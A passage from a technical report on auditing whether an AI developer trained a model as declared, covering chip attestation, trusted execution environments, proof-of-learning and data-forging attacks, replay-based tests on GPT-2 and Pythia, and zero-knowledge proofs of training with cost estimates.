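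As the firmware loads, the chip hashes it and its settings. These hashes are called measurements. To check them, an auditor sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number and the measurements with its key. The random number shows that the signed response is new. The auditor then verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with the hashes of approved versions, called reference values.

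Attestation can also cover the training software. Many server processors can create a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates a running program even from the machine's administrator. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) uses Intel's version to let people run sensitive work on strangers' computers. An auditor needs similar protection against interference by the developer, which owns the machines.

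*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes efforts by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, to use TEEs to record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, keys in the main processor and the accelerator sign a record of the software that loads first. A temporary key then signs any code or data that loads later. If the developer hands over its detailed logs, an auditor can check them against the signatures.

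An attestation proves that a chip with a genuine key loaded a program with a particular digest. To know what the program does, the auditor has to read its source code and confirm that it compiles to a program with the same digest. Even then, an attacker might have exploited a bug to take over the program after it loaded.

The attestation proves nothing about the training data unless the program checks or records that data. If the approved program reads whatever files it finds, its measurement will be the same whether or not the developer added the undeclared text of deviation B. If the program instead compares each file with the approved manifest and stops at any mismatch, its measurement is evidence that all the data came from the manifest. Similarly, in deviation E, a change to the grader's code would change its measurement, but a change to a settings file would not unless the measurement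 included that file.

A developer can also run other software with attestation switched off. Petrie and Aarne note that such records can show how someone used the hardware but can't prevent other uses. The auditor therefore has to compare the signed records with the chip-hour ledger and find another explanation for any hours the records don't cover.

It is unclear how much of a frontier run current products can cover. Nvidia sells its version as Confidential Computing. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that an early release worked within a single server but not across several. A year later, Ansari concluded that the technology suited small tasks on one chip better than full frontier runs. But Ansari relied on a 2025 source, which also reported that Nvidia had suggested adding multi-chip support in its next generation. The limit may therefore not apply to the newest hardware.

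### From firmware updates to new silicon

A firmware update could add weight snapshots to chips that already have secure boot and the other security features, but the manufacturer would have to write or at least sign it. Nvidia set a commercial precedent when it used firmware to restrict cryptocurrency mining on its chips. Ansari notes that the H100 also has counters for operations and memory accesses, which firmware could report. They are the cheapest way to measure compute on the chip, but also the easiest to falsify, because Nvidia built them for debugging.

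Other proposals add new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes flexHEGs, which combine a "guarantee processor" with a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor observes what the chip does, checks it against rules that the parties can agree to update, and signs a certificate without revealing the model or the data. In one version, Petrie and Aarne would build the processor into the component that connects the accelerator to the network, so that all data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through it. They also want the processor to be fast enough to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so it could spot-check the chip's arithmetic.

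An audit of a finished run needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering, while a promise about future use would require one that disables the chip when someone breaks in.

Petrie's *Guaranteeable Memory* proposes placing a small monitoring chip, or chiplet, under the accelerator's memory stacks, where it would be hard to tamper with. The chiplet could take snapshots of the weights, record instructions and recheck randomly chosen calculations. The auditor wouldn't have to trust the main chip, and the design could work with several makers' accelerators because they use the same memory standard.

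The extra circuits wouldn't necessarily take up much space. Ansari describes a separate design, also by Petrie, that would spread 10,000 security blocks across a chip to limit how much computing it does without authorisation. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all 10,000 would use less than 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Published estimates show that getting such designs into enough chips would take years.

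| Change | Who has to act | Time claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Signed software records | Developer, using security features already on its chips | Relatively fast; no figure given (Petrie and Aarne) |
| Retrofitted flexHEG | A hardware maker and the data centre's owner | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation (Scher and Thiergart) |
| flexHEG built into new accelerators | Chip maker | 3.7–7.9 years until older chips no longer matter at the frontier (Petrie and Aarne) |
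| On-chip compute meter | Chip maker | 1.5–4 years of development, then 4 more to spread widely (Ansari, citing an earlier study) |

The 3.7–7.9 years consist of 1–4 years to change all the leading chip designs and 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones. If chip makers began in January 2027, the process would end between late 2030 and late 2034. The estimates for on-chip meters add up to 5.5–8 years, so with the same start they would be ready in mid-2032 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the largest wave of data centre construction, but by their own figures only a retrofit could have met that date.

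*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reaches the more optimistic conclusion that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would avoid the wait for new accelerators by adding narrow-purpose verification hardware to the data centres, and would also need a shared, mutually verified data centre.

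The estimates depend on someone paying for the work, and progress by 2026 was limited. Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It lists on-chip meters, flexHEGs and training records based on Shavit's snapshots under "requires R&D", the category for plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. TEEs get the same rating for use by regulators, even though companies already sell them for other purposes. A flexHEG prototype that measures power existed by 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, but the full design requires much more than a power sensor.

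They suggest that developers would accept a 1–2% increase in cost in typical cases, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level political support. These are rough guesses and don't show what the hardware would cost. Legal pressure also seems weak. Ansari reviewed policy in the EU, the US and the UK and found that all three relied on compute figures reported by developers, with no independent technical check.

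### Objections to trusting the chip

A developer has unlimited physical access to its own chips. Shavit accepts the general view in hardware security that such access is enough to defeat attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware. Someone who extracts a chip's key, for example, could use it to sign false reports. But Shavit argues that most physical attacks leave damage that an inspector would find, especially if the chips have tamper-evident packaging. To falsify the logs of 1,000 chips this way, the developer would have to damage all of them, and the same sample of 48 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Ansari also argues for making tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors do, instead of trying to make it impossible.

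This answer doesn't work for attacks that cause no physical damage. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, an Intel TEE. An attack that exploits a software flaw might work on every chip at once and leave no damage for an inspector to find. The manufacturer could fix the flaw, but the auditor would still have reason to doubt reports signed before the fix. Petrie and Aarne still think that TEEs may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it difficult to hide a major effort to break them.

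The auditor also has to trust the manufacturer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes TEEs as fast but dependent on trust in the hardware vendor, and advocates cryptographic proofs partly for that reason. A manufacturer controls the keys, the signed firmware and usually the reference values. This is a particular problem with a company such as Google, which designs its own accelerators and trains frontier models on them. In principle, it could sign firmware for its own use that skipped the logging. An outside inspection of the chip might not resolve the problem, since Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single technique could verify a chip's design and manufacture against a highly capable adversary.

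Published designs would reduce this dependence. By 2023, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to use Caliptra, an open design for the component that a chip's security depends on. Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing guarantee processors from three manufacturers and acting on a result only if at least two agree on it. A regulator can also question manufacturers within its jurisdiction under threat of penalty.

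Older chips are a more immediate gap. Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. He expects these older chips to matter less as newer ones overtake them. The reviewer can require the approved run to use suitable chips, but a developer could do undeclared work on old ones. The old chips must still appear in the chip-hour ledger, and the auditor could monitor them with external sensors.

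Developers may worry that logging hardware will expose their secrets or let someone shut down their chips. The snapshots stay in the developer's own storage, and the auditor receives only digests. If a sampled chip has to go to a neutral site, the developer can remove storage devices first. Confidentiality is harder to protect when the auditor tests whether a transcript explains a digest, because the test uses the data and weights themselves. Remote shutdown is a separate function and isn't needed to check a finished run. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any device that can both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

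## Re-running samples of the training: proof of training data

A snapshot of a chip's memory shows what the weights were at one moment, but the auditor still has to test whether the declared data and code would have produced them. The auditor can do this directly by loading an earlier checkpoint, repeating the declared training, and comparing the result with the next checkpoint. A dishonest developer will have designed its training transcript to pass that comparison, so the auditor needs to know how someone could fake one.

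### Proof of learning and how to fool it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed re-running parts of training to settle disputes over who trained a model. The owner keeps a checkpoint every *k* steps, a list of the data used at each step, digests of that data, and the training settings. A thief who copied only the final weights has no such record. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between checkpoints, re-runs the intervals with the largest changes in each pass through the data, and rejects the record if any result differs from the recorded checkpoint by more than a set tolerance. It checks the largest changes because ordinary updates are small, and a forger who takes shortcuts would probably need a few large ones.

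Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from the final weights to a plausible starting point takes at least as much computing as training forwards. Other researchers soon found ways to produce false proofs with little computing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that fully fixing this depends on a better understanding of optimisation.

A forger can choose convenient starting weights, which is why the plan has to specify them. Choi and colleagues describe how a forger can also invent or reorder training data so that each batch pushes the weights in the direction the forger wants.

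Data forging suits a dishonest developer better, because it keeps the real checkpoints and falsifies only the data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual method. To hide a batch, the developer draws many candidate batches from acceptable data and reports the one that would have produced the most similar weights. It then blames the remaining difference on hardware noise.

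Proof of learning also assumes that the opponent wants to save computing. A developer hiding a deviation has already run the training and may be willing to use more computing to conceal it. Replaying only the segments where the weights change most is risky against such a developer, because it knows in advance which segments the auditor will choose.

### The problem stated formally

Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, which they call proof of training data. Suppose the developer trained on an ordered dataset *D\** with settings *M\**, saved the checkpoints *J\**, and ended with the weights *W\**. A valid protocol tells the developer how to train and the auditor how to check, and it guarantees two things:

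- If the developer reports *D\**, *M\** and *J\** truthfully, the auditor accepts with probability at least 1 − δ₁.
- If the developer reports a different dataset, with any settings and checkpoints that it could feasibly compute, the auditor rejects with probability at least 1 − δ₂.

Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far smaller than one half. The guarantees are probabilistic because the hardware adds noise and the auditor samples at random.

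To meet this standard, a protocol needs uniqueness and faithfulness. Uniqueness means the developer can't find a second dataset that would produce the same final weights in a genuine training run. Faithfulness means the auditor can detect checkpoints that training on the reported data would not have produced. Replaying segments of the run tests only faithfulness. If a developer chose its starting weights to suit a false dataset, every replayed segment could match the reported checkpoints.

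Choi and colleagues offer a set of tests without a mathematical guarantee, and they don't claim to have met the standard. They accept that any check that uses much less compute than repeating the whole run will miss a difference of a few data points.

### A seed made from the data

Their answer to the uniqueness problem is to take the starting weights and the order of the data out of the developer's hands. Both come from a seed that depends on every item in the dataset:

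s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d₁* to *dₐ* are the data items, and ∘ joins strings end to end. The developer chooses *r*, a 32-bit random number, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public generators turn *s* into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. The last items in that order stay out of training and serve as validation data.

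To invent a batch that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, the developer has to know what the weights will be when training reaches that batch. But changing even one character of the data changes the seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. So each time the developer adjusts the batch, the weights it was designed for change too.

It could instead try many values of *r* to find one that leads to the weights it wants, but it would have to complete a training run to test each one. Choi and colleagues argue informally that almost all values would lead to weights far from the desired ones, because a layer with *b* units works identically with its units in any of *b*! orders (*b* × (*b* − 1) × … × 1), and training is equally likely to end in any of them. They admit that the argument fails for some simple models, such as linear ones, which end up near the same weights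 wherever they start.

In the example plan, the reviewer already holds a Merkle root of the data files, which could replace the long chain of digests. When the data arrives in stages, as Marin's did, the developer can derive a new seed for each stage, as long as each stage is large.

### Screening every checkpoint

The auditor next checks whether the checkpoints fit the declared data. The transcript divides the run into segments, where segment *i* is the training between checkpoints Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ. A few tests that need little compute can cover every segment.

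One test measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints, ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. If the developer joined the beginning of one run to the end of another, the weights would move much further at the join than in neighbouring segments. The auditor also checks that the validation loss changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next.

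The other tests use the fact that a model predicts text slightly better just after training on it. The memorisation score of a data point *d* at weights *W* is

M(d, W) = mean validation loss at W − loss on d at W

and its jump over segment *i* is

ΔM(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁).

In an honest transcript, the average score of a segment's data peaks at the checkpoint immediately after that segment, then falls as the model forgets that data.

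To test the order of the data, the auditor samples points from a segment and counts how many jumped by more than the median for the whole training set. If the segment were unrelated to the checkpoint, about half would, and the chance of 600 or more out of 1,000 doing so would be less than one in a billion.

The auditor can also estimate how much of a segment the developer skipped. Data that the model never saw should behave like validation data, so the auditor finds the jump that only the lowest tenth of validation points fall below, and counts how many of the segment's declared points fall below it too:

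λ = share of declared points below the line / share of validation points below the line

If 4% of the declared points are below the line, λ is 0.4, and the developer skipped at most about 40% of the segment. This is an upper limit because some points the model did train on will also fall below the line.

These memorisation tests need only forward passes, which use about a third as much compute as training on the same text. For each segment, the auditor runs four samples, each 1% of the segment, so the tests use 4 × 1% ÷ 3, or about 1.3%, of the original training compute.

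### Replaying the suspicious segments

Any segment that fails a test goes on a list for re-execution. The auditor loads Wᵢ₋₁, trains on the declared data and obtains its own result, Rᵢ. The tolerance in the plan applies to this ratio:

error = ‖Rᵢ − Wᵢ‖ / [½ (‖Rᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁‖)]

The segment fails if the error exceeds the tolerance. The auditor can then repeat it several times to see how much honest results vary.

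The list should also include random segments. If the developer secretly added data to every segment, all the weight changes would grow together and none would stand out, but replaying a random segment would still expose the difference.

### Experiments on small models

Choi and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 8.8 billion tokens of web text over 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments. They then faked transcripts in several ways.

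| False transcript | What exposed it | What missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs glued together after the 9th checkpoint | A sudden jump in the weights; the later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier segments | – |
| Invented checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones | Memorisation scores, using 1% of the data | Validation loss, if the forger spaced the points carefully |
| 50% more web text, or 5% more data in the form of computer code, added to one segment | An unusually large weight change, then re-execution | Memorisation scores |
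| 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data skipped | λ, using 1% of the data | – |

Adding data to the training run is one of the most tempting ways to cheat. Memorisation scores can't reveal it because the auditor doesn't know which text to test, so the only defences are checking the weight changes and re-executing parts of the training.

The researchers repeated some of the tests on Pythia, a family of open models whose developer, EleutherAI, published the exact order of the training data. Memorisation became easier to see as the models grew from 70 million to 1 billion parameters. λ was too loose to be useful for the smallest model but gave a tight limit for those with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. When the researchers added about 3% more text to one segment of the 70-million-parameter model's training data, they detected the addition by re-execution.

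The largest Pythia model tested is 400 times smaller than the one in the example plan. The trend with size is encouraging, but memorisation weakened towards the end of training, when the learning rate is low. By then, it had almost disappeared in a 1% sample for the 70-million-parameter model but remained clear in the largest model.

A modest amount of extra data in only a few segments can escape all the tests. It doesn't move the weights enough to stand out, and the auditor is unlikely to pick those segments at random. For the same reasons, the method can't reliably find a single copyrighted book or the few examples needed to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer might shrink a suspicious weight change by secretly lowering the learning rate for a while, though they didn't test whether this would spoil the model.

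The protocol doesn't apply to RL, because a seed made from the data can fix the order of the data only if the data exists before training begins.

### Why identical runs end with different weights

Honest replays rarely match exactly because computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it instead adds the two 4s first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips keep more digits, but a training run contains so many sums that the small differences build up.

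The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on how the software divides the work among the chip's circuits, and this division varies with the chip model, the software version and the batch size. Some software also uses atomic additions, in which parallel parts of the chip add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The order then changes from one run to the next, even on the same chip.

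Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier, ResNet-20, and compared the error with the distance between two models trained separately from different starting weights. The error was 0.1% of that distance after replaying a single step and 95.5% after replaying the whole run, so the full copy was almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. An auditor therefore has to replay short segments, each starting from the developer's own checkpoint. The tolerance has to be larger than the biggest error from replaying an honestly reported segment and much smaller than the distance between separately trained models.

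A large error tolerance makes forgery easier. Suliman and colleagues found that existing data forging attacks usually produce much larger errors relative to the recorded weights than the noise in an honest re-run does, often by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who first measures that noise and sets the tolerance accordingly would catch these attacks. They disagree with earlier researchers who wanted auditors to accept no error, because exact reproduction is often impossible without the original hardware and software. They also call for more research on forging attacks, since better ones may appear.

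### Exact replay

If a replay could match the record bit for bit, the auditor would need no tolerance. In 2021, when Jia and colleagues switched on the settings that make operations repeatable, training slowed considerably and accuracy fell by more than a percentage point. Even with these settings, the error over a whole run fell only to 57% of the yardstick for ResNet-20 and didn't fall at all for the larger ResNet-50.

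Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, made training produce exactly the same results on three types of Nvidia chip. The developer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the model needs and round the results at each stage, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally a number falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds it up and the other rounds it down. The developer logs which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. The method worked on ResNet-50, which has 23 million parameters, and on GPT-2.

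The scheme could be difficult to scale up. The tested version used 64-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at less than a tenth of its 16-bit speed. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many chips at once to future work. The scheme also has the auditor repeat the entire run, which a regulator could hardly afford for a frontier model.

Even an auditor who replays only samples would benefit from one part of it, the search for the first step at which the two sides disagree. Both sides store digests of their weights in a Merkle tree and compare them by binary search, which takes about ten comparisons for a segment of 1,000 steps. A court could then have someone repeat only the disputed step, without having to judge an argument about tolerances.

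Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that much of the apparent randomness in running finished models comes from missing records. Ordinary software gave bit-for-bit identical results whenever the chip model, weights, software versions, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. Two A100s in different data centres produced exactly the same results. The exceptions were a few models that stored their weights in a compressed format and unpacked them with atomic additions.

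Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts how several Nvidia chips round numbers while running only on ordinary processors. For a model with 4 billion parameters, it matched the real chips in every value compared, including 71 million in one attention test. An auditor could therefore check some work without owning the same chips. But the results depend on details a developer might not think to record. For example, moving between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

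These experiments covered inference, not training. Training adds the backward pass and the exchange of results among thousands of chips, and some of the fastest software for the backward pass uses atomic additions. Cankaya notes that repeatable alternatives exist and that frontier developers already prefer them for stability, citing DeepSeek's report on its V4 models. The strongest direct evidence for training is still the test by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, in which exact repeatability reduced speed by less than a tenth. That test used one server, so it doesn't show how much a cluster of 16,384 chips would slow down.

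If exact replay worked at that scale, the developer could file a digest of the weights after every step. The example run has about 940,000 steps, so at 32 bytes each the digests would fill only 30 megabytes. A forged batch would then have to produce exactly the same update as the real one. Suliman and colleagues, who studied this problem for simple networks, suspect that finding such a batch among valid data is computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

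The plan would have to require repeatable software from the start and a record of every change in hardware layout, such as Marin's move from four groups of chips to three. The auditor would also need a rule for mismatches not caused by cheating, since a faulty chip can silently corrupt a sum.

### What re-execution would cost

With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the example run has 938 segments of 16 billion tokens each. The table shows the cost of checking them at the speed of the original cluster, using the estimate of $60–120 million for the whole run.

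| Check | Share of the run's compute | Time on 16,384 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation tests on every segment, 1% of data | 1.3% | 20 hours | $0.8–1.6 million |
| Replay of one segment | 0.1% | 1.6 hours | $64,000–130,000 |
| Replay of 57 random segments | 6% | 4 days | $3.6–7.3 million |
| Replay of 420 random segments | 45% | 29 days | $27–54 million |

Replaying 57 segments gives a 95% chance of catching a developer that altered 5% of all segments. Replaying 420 gives the same chance if the developer altered only five segments, or about 0.5%. The sampling formula would give 59 and about 560, because it allows the auditor to draw the same segment twice.

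Shorter segments would reduce the computation needed for each replay but require more storage. To resume training properly, the auditor needs the optimiser's internal state as well as the weights. Adam, a common optimiser, keeps two running averages for every weight. At four bytes each, these averages would add 3.2 terabytes to each 800-gigabyte checkpoint.

To avoid storing so much, Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor name a segment and the developer retrain it on its own cluster, saving checkpoints much closer together than in the original run. The auditor then replays only some of the short stretches between these checkpoints. If the new checkpoints were ten steps apart, replaying one stretch would take a regulator with 128 chips about two hours at the same efficiency. The developer still needs 1.6 hours of cluster time for each segment, but the regulator doesn't need its own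 frontier cluster. An exact match would be harder to get on so few chips, because dividing the work differently changes the rounding.

All these checks require the auditor to handle the developer's data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest using a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Zero-knowledge proofs are meant to avoid the disclosure altogether.

### Applying the tests to deviations A, B and D

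If the developer in deviation A put 20% more text into every batch, every segment would contain undeclared data, so none would look unusual beside its neighbours. Replaying a single random segment would probably still expose the extra text, since replays detected additions of 3–5% in the small models.

If the developer instead kept training after the declared end, it would have to conceal about 187,500 extra steps in its transcript, either by leaving a jump in the weights or by filling the gap with false checkpoints. A jump might be hard to notice at the very end, when the learning rate is low and memorisation is faint. The auditor should therefore always replay the last few segments as well as random ones.

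The result for deviation B depends on where the developer put the undeclared text. If it put all 75 billion tokens in one place, they would fill about five segments, and the model would never have seen the data declared for those segments. λ would be close to 1, so the memorisation tests would flag those segments with much less compute than 420 replays.

If the developer mixed the text evenly through the run, it would make up only 0.5% of each segment. λ can't detect a share that small, because even an honest segment of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model gave a value of about 0.05 when the checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart. Choi and colleagues didn't test whether re-execution with a tolerance could detect a replacement this small. Exact replay would detect it, because each batch of 16 million tokens would contain about 80,000 undeclared ones, so repeating any one step with the declared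 data would give a different digest. For this deviation, repeatable training could matter more than a larger sample. Neither kind of replay would help if the developer had listed the text in its manifest under a misleading name, so the data audit would have to check for that.

Deviation D is the easiest of the three to catch. The auditor generates the starting weights from the seed and compares them with the first checkpoint. If the developer declared the correct random weights but started from trained ones, the first segment of the transcript has to cover the whole change from random to trained weights. Replaying that segment takes 1.6 hours and would produce weights far from the next checkpoint. The developer could spread the change over several invented checkpoints, but they would fail the memorisation tests unless the developer trained each one on the declared data, which would change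 the weights again.

A plan may allow a run to start from an existing model. That model then needs its own transcript, and so does any model before it. Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust and point out that the chances of acceptance multiply along it. If an honest transcript passes 95% of the time, three in a row all pass only 86% of the time, so each earlier model in the chain makes a false alarm more likely.

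## Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, so the auditor could use one to check the training without seeing the data or weights. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the developer would have to prove that the new weights came from running the declared procedure on the committed data with the agreed settings. The auditor would need only the proof and the digests filed with the plan. If the proof covered every step, it would rule out small deviations that checking a sample of steps could miss.

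Secrecy matters less when a domestic auditor checks the run than when a rival state does, because the domestic reviewer has already read much of the plan and a regulator can demand the rest. It still helps, because an auditor who never holds the weights can't leak them.

### One training step as a proof

Proof systems work with equations built from addition and multiplication, usually on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The developer has to express the whole training step in this form. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, do so for networks whose layers multiply their inputs *X* by their weights *W* to get *Z*, then replace every negative number in *Z* with zero to get the output *A*. For one layer, the proof goes roughly as follows:

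1. The developer commits to the data and the current weights. This kind of commitment works like a digest, but the developer can also prove facts about the hidden numbers.
2. The developer runs the step and commits to the intermediate results, including *Z*, *A* and the gradients, which show how the error depends on each number.
3. For the forward pass, the developer proves that *Z* = *X* × *W* and that *A* is *Z* without its negative numbers.
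4. For the backward pass, it proves that the gradients follow from the error by the same kinds of operation.
5. For the update, it proves that the new weights equal the old weights minus the learning rate times their gradient. The next step starts from the commitment to the new weights.
6. The developer folds the proofs of many steps into one.

Testing a matrix product takes much less work than recomputing it. To test whether *Z* = *X* × *W*, the auditor can pick a random vector *r* and check that *X* × (*W* × *r*) = *Z* × *r*. If *Z* had even one wrong number, the two sides would almost certainly differ. zkDL uses a related method called sumcheck, which tests a sum of a million terms in 20 short rounds of random questions and can keep the terms hidden.

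Replacing negative numbers with zero is neither addition nor multiplication. Sun and colleagues therefore split each number *z* into its size *m* and a sign bit *s*, which is 1 if *z* is positive and 0 if it is negative. The developer then proves three equations:

z = m × (2s − 1),  a = m × s,  g_z = g_a × s

Here *a* is the output, and *g_a* and *g_z* are the gradients for *a* and *z*. The developer also has to show that *m* isn't negative and that *s* is 0 or 1. The auditor can test all three equations together by multiplying the second by a random number and the third by that number's square, then adding all three.

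zkDL folds matching operations from different layers and steps into a stack and proves them together. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that combines proofs recursively so that the latest one covers every step so far. That proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, regardless of how long the run is.

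### Model sizes and proving times

*VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to language models with billions of parameters, but only for low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added weights. The VeriLoRA times below are the developers' figures, as listed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 review by Xia, Xu and Wang of the resources that proofs require.

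| System | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Each update, with many provable together | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second per update on 64 images |
| Kaizen | All updates so far | 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per update on 16 images |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA update | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds |

Xia and colleagues also timed VeriLoRA themselves. For a model with 7 billion parameters, proving one update took 38 seconds on 64 tokens and 253 seconds on 2,048 tokens, or 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the update itself. VeriLoRA's developers had put the slowdown at about 1,000 times. Wang worked on both papers, so this test wasn't independent, though it found a larger slowdown than the developers had reported. Proving an update to a 13-billion-parameter model took 327 seconds and needed 56 gigabytes of memory, too much for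 the smaller of the two chips tested.

At that speed, proving LoRA fine-tuning of the 13-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens, one 2,048-token sequence at a time, would take about five years on one chip or two weeks on 128 chips. Checking the proofs would take about a seventh as long. This would be slow and expensive, but a regulator could conceivably require it for an important fine-tuning job.

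Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. For one update of the 7-billion-parameter model, these results take up about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so VeriLoRA works through the layers one at a time. All these systems also convert the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, so the proof describes a slightly different computation from an ordinary training run.

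Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate from Baker and colleagues that using existing methods to prove a whole training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000. At that rate, the example's 64 days of pretraining would take about 88,000 years on the same cluster.

### Proofs about the finished model

A developer could avoid most of this work by proving a property of the final model instead of proving every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, prove that a model lies within a certain distance of the mathematically best one. The size of the statement doesn't depend on the number of training steps. They also worried that a developer could bias a model by choosing a convenient random seed, even if it carried out every step correctly. However, their method works only for convex problems, whose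 error surface is shaped like a bowl, and neural networks have more complicated error surfaces.

zkLLMPoT, a 2026 system that Xia and colleagues describe, works on language models with 1.1 to 13 billion parameters. The developer commits to a checkpoint, the auditor chooses some inputs, and the developer proves that the model achieves the claimed loss or other training objective on them. For a 512-token input, proving the operations that the system covers took 41–59 seconds for the smaller models and 131 seconds for the largest.

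Such a proof could confirm a benchmark score without exposing the weights, but the score is weak evidence that the developer followed the plan. Deviation A would barely change the loss, and a model trained on forbidden data might score just as well as one trained without it.

### Committing to everything and proving a sample

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that the 500,000-fold cost comes from the existing methods and isn't inherent in zero-knowledge proofs. In their design, the developer commits to intermediate results throughout the run but proves only the operations that the auditor selects:

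1. Before training, the developer publishes a digest of the architecture specification, dataset and starting weights. The auditor commits to a secret random seed that will determine the sample.
2. The developer proves one complete training step on examples that the auditor picks from the dataset. This shows that the filed digests correspond to a program that actually runs.
3. During training, the chips compute Merkle roots for six sets of numbers in each layer at every step and add them to a chain of digests. Network taps separately hash the traffic between servers.
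4. At the end, the auditor signs the last digest, which freezes the chain, and only then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers to check.
5. The developer repeats the selected operations on its own chips and gives the results to a public checking program. The program tests them against the frozen digests and produces a proof that they passed.

To verify the chips' floating-point arithmetic, the checking program recomputes randomly chosen entries of *Z*, adding the numbers in the same order as the chips did. If 1% of the entries were wrong, a check of 4,605 random entries would miss the error with a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The program can't use the random-vector test, because rounding would make the two sides differ even when *Z* was correct.

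The proof for a step can also include a running total of the compute used, and no valid proof exists if the total exceeds the plan's limit. The auditor would learn the number of layers and the model's approximate size, but not the rest of the architecture.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B:

| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost |
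|---|---|---|
| One operation | Up to 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

A suggested mix of 10,610 checks, including ten whole steps, would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Secrecy remains expensive even in this design, because proving a whole step would cost roughly 100 to 200 times as much as replaying it.

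### How firm the estimates are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the training overhead at 2–10%. Most of this comes from making training exactly repeatable, a figure taken from their one-server test. The rest, 0.5–1.5% for computing the digests, is an estimate that assumes better software than they have now. Large runs often also split each layer across the chips in a server. The only repeatable ways they found to combine the chips' results cut transfer speed by 64–89%, which could add another 6–10% to each step's time. They expect to avoid most of this slowdown by writing custom software and transferring data while the chips compute.

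Xia and colleagues cite a fine-tuning system that also commits to intermediate results during training but re-executes samples in trusted hardware instead of proving them. Its reported overhead was 11–36%. This doesn't refute the lower estimate, because the designs differ, but it suggests that the overhead of committing needs testing on a real system.

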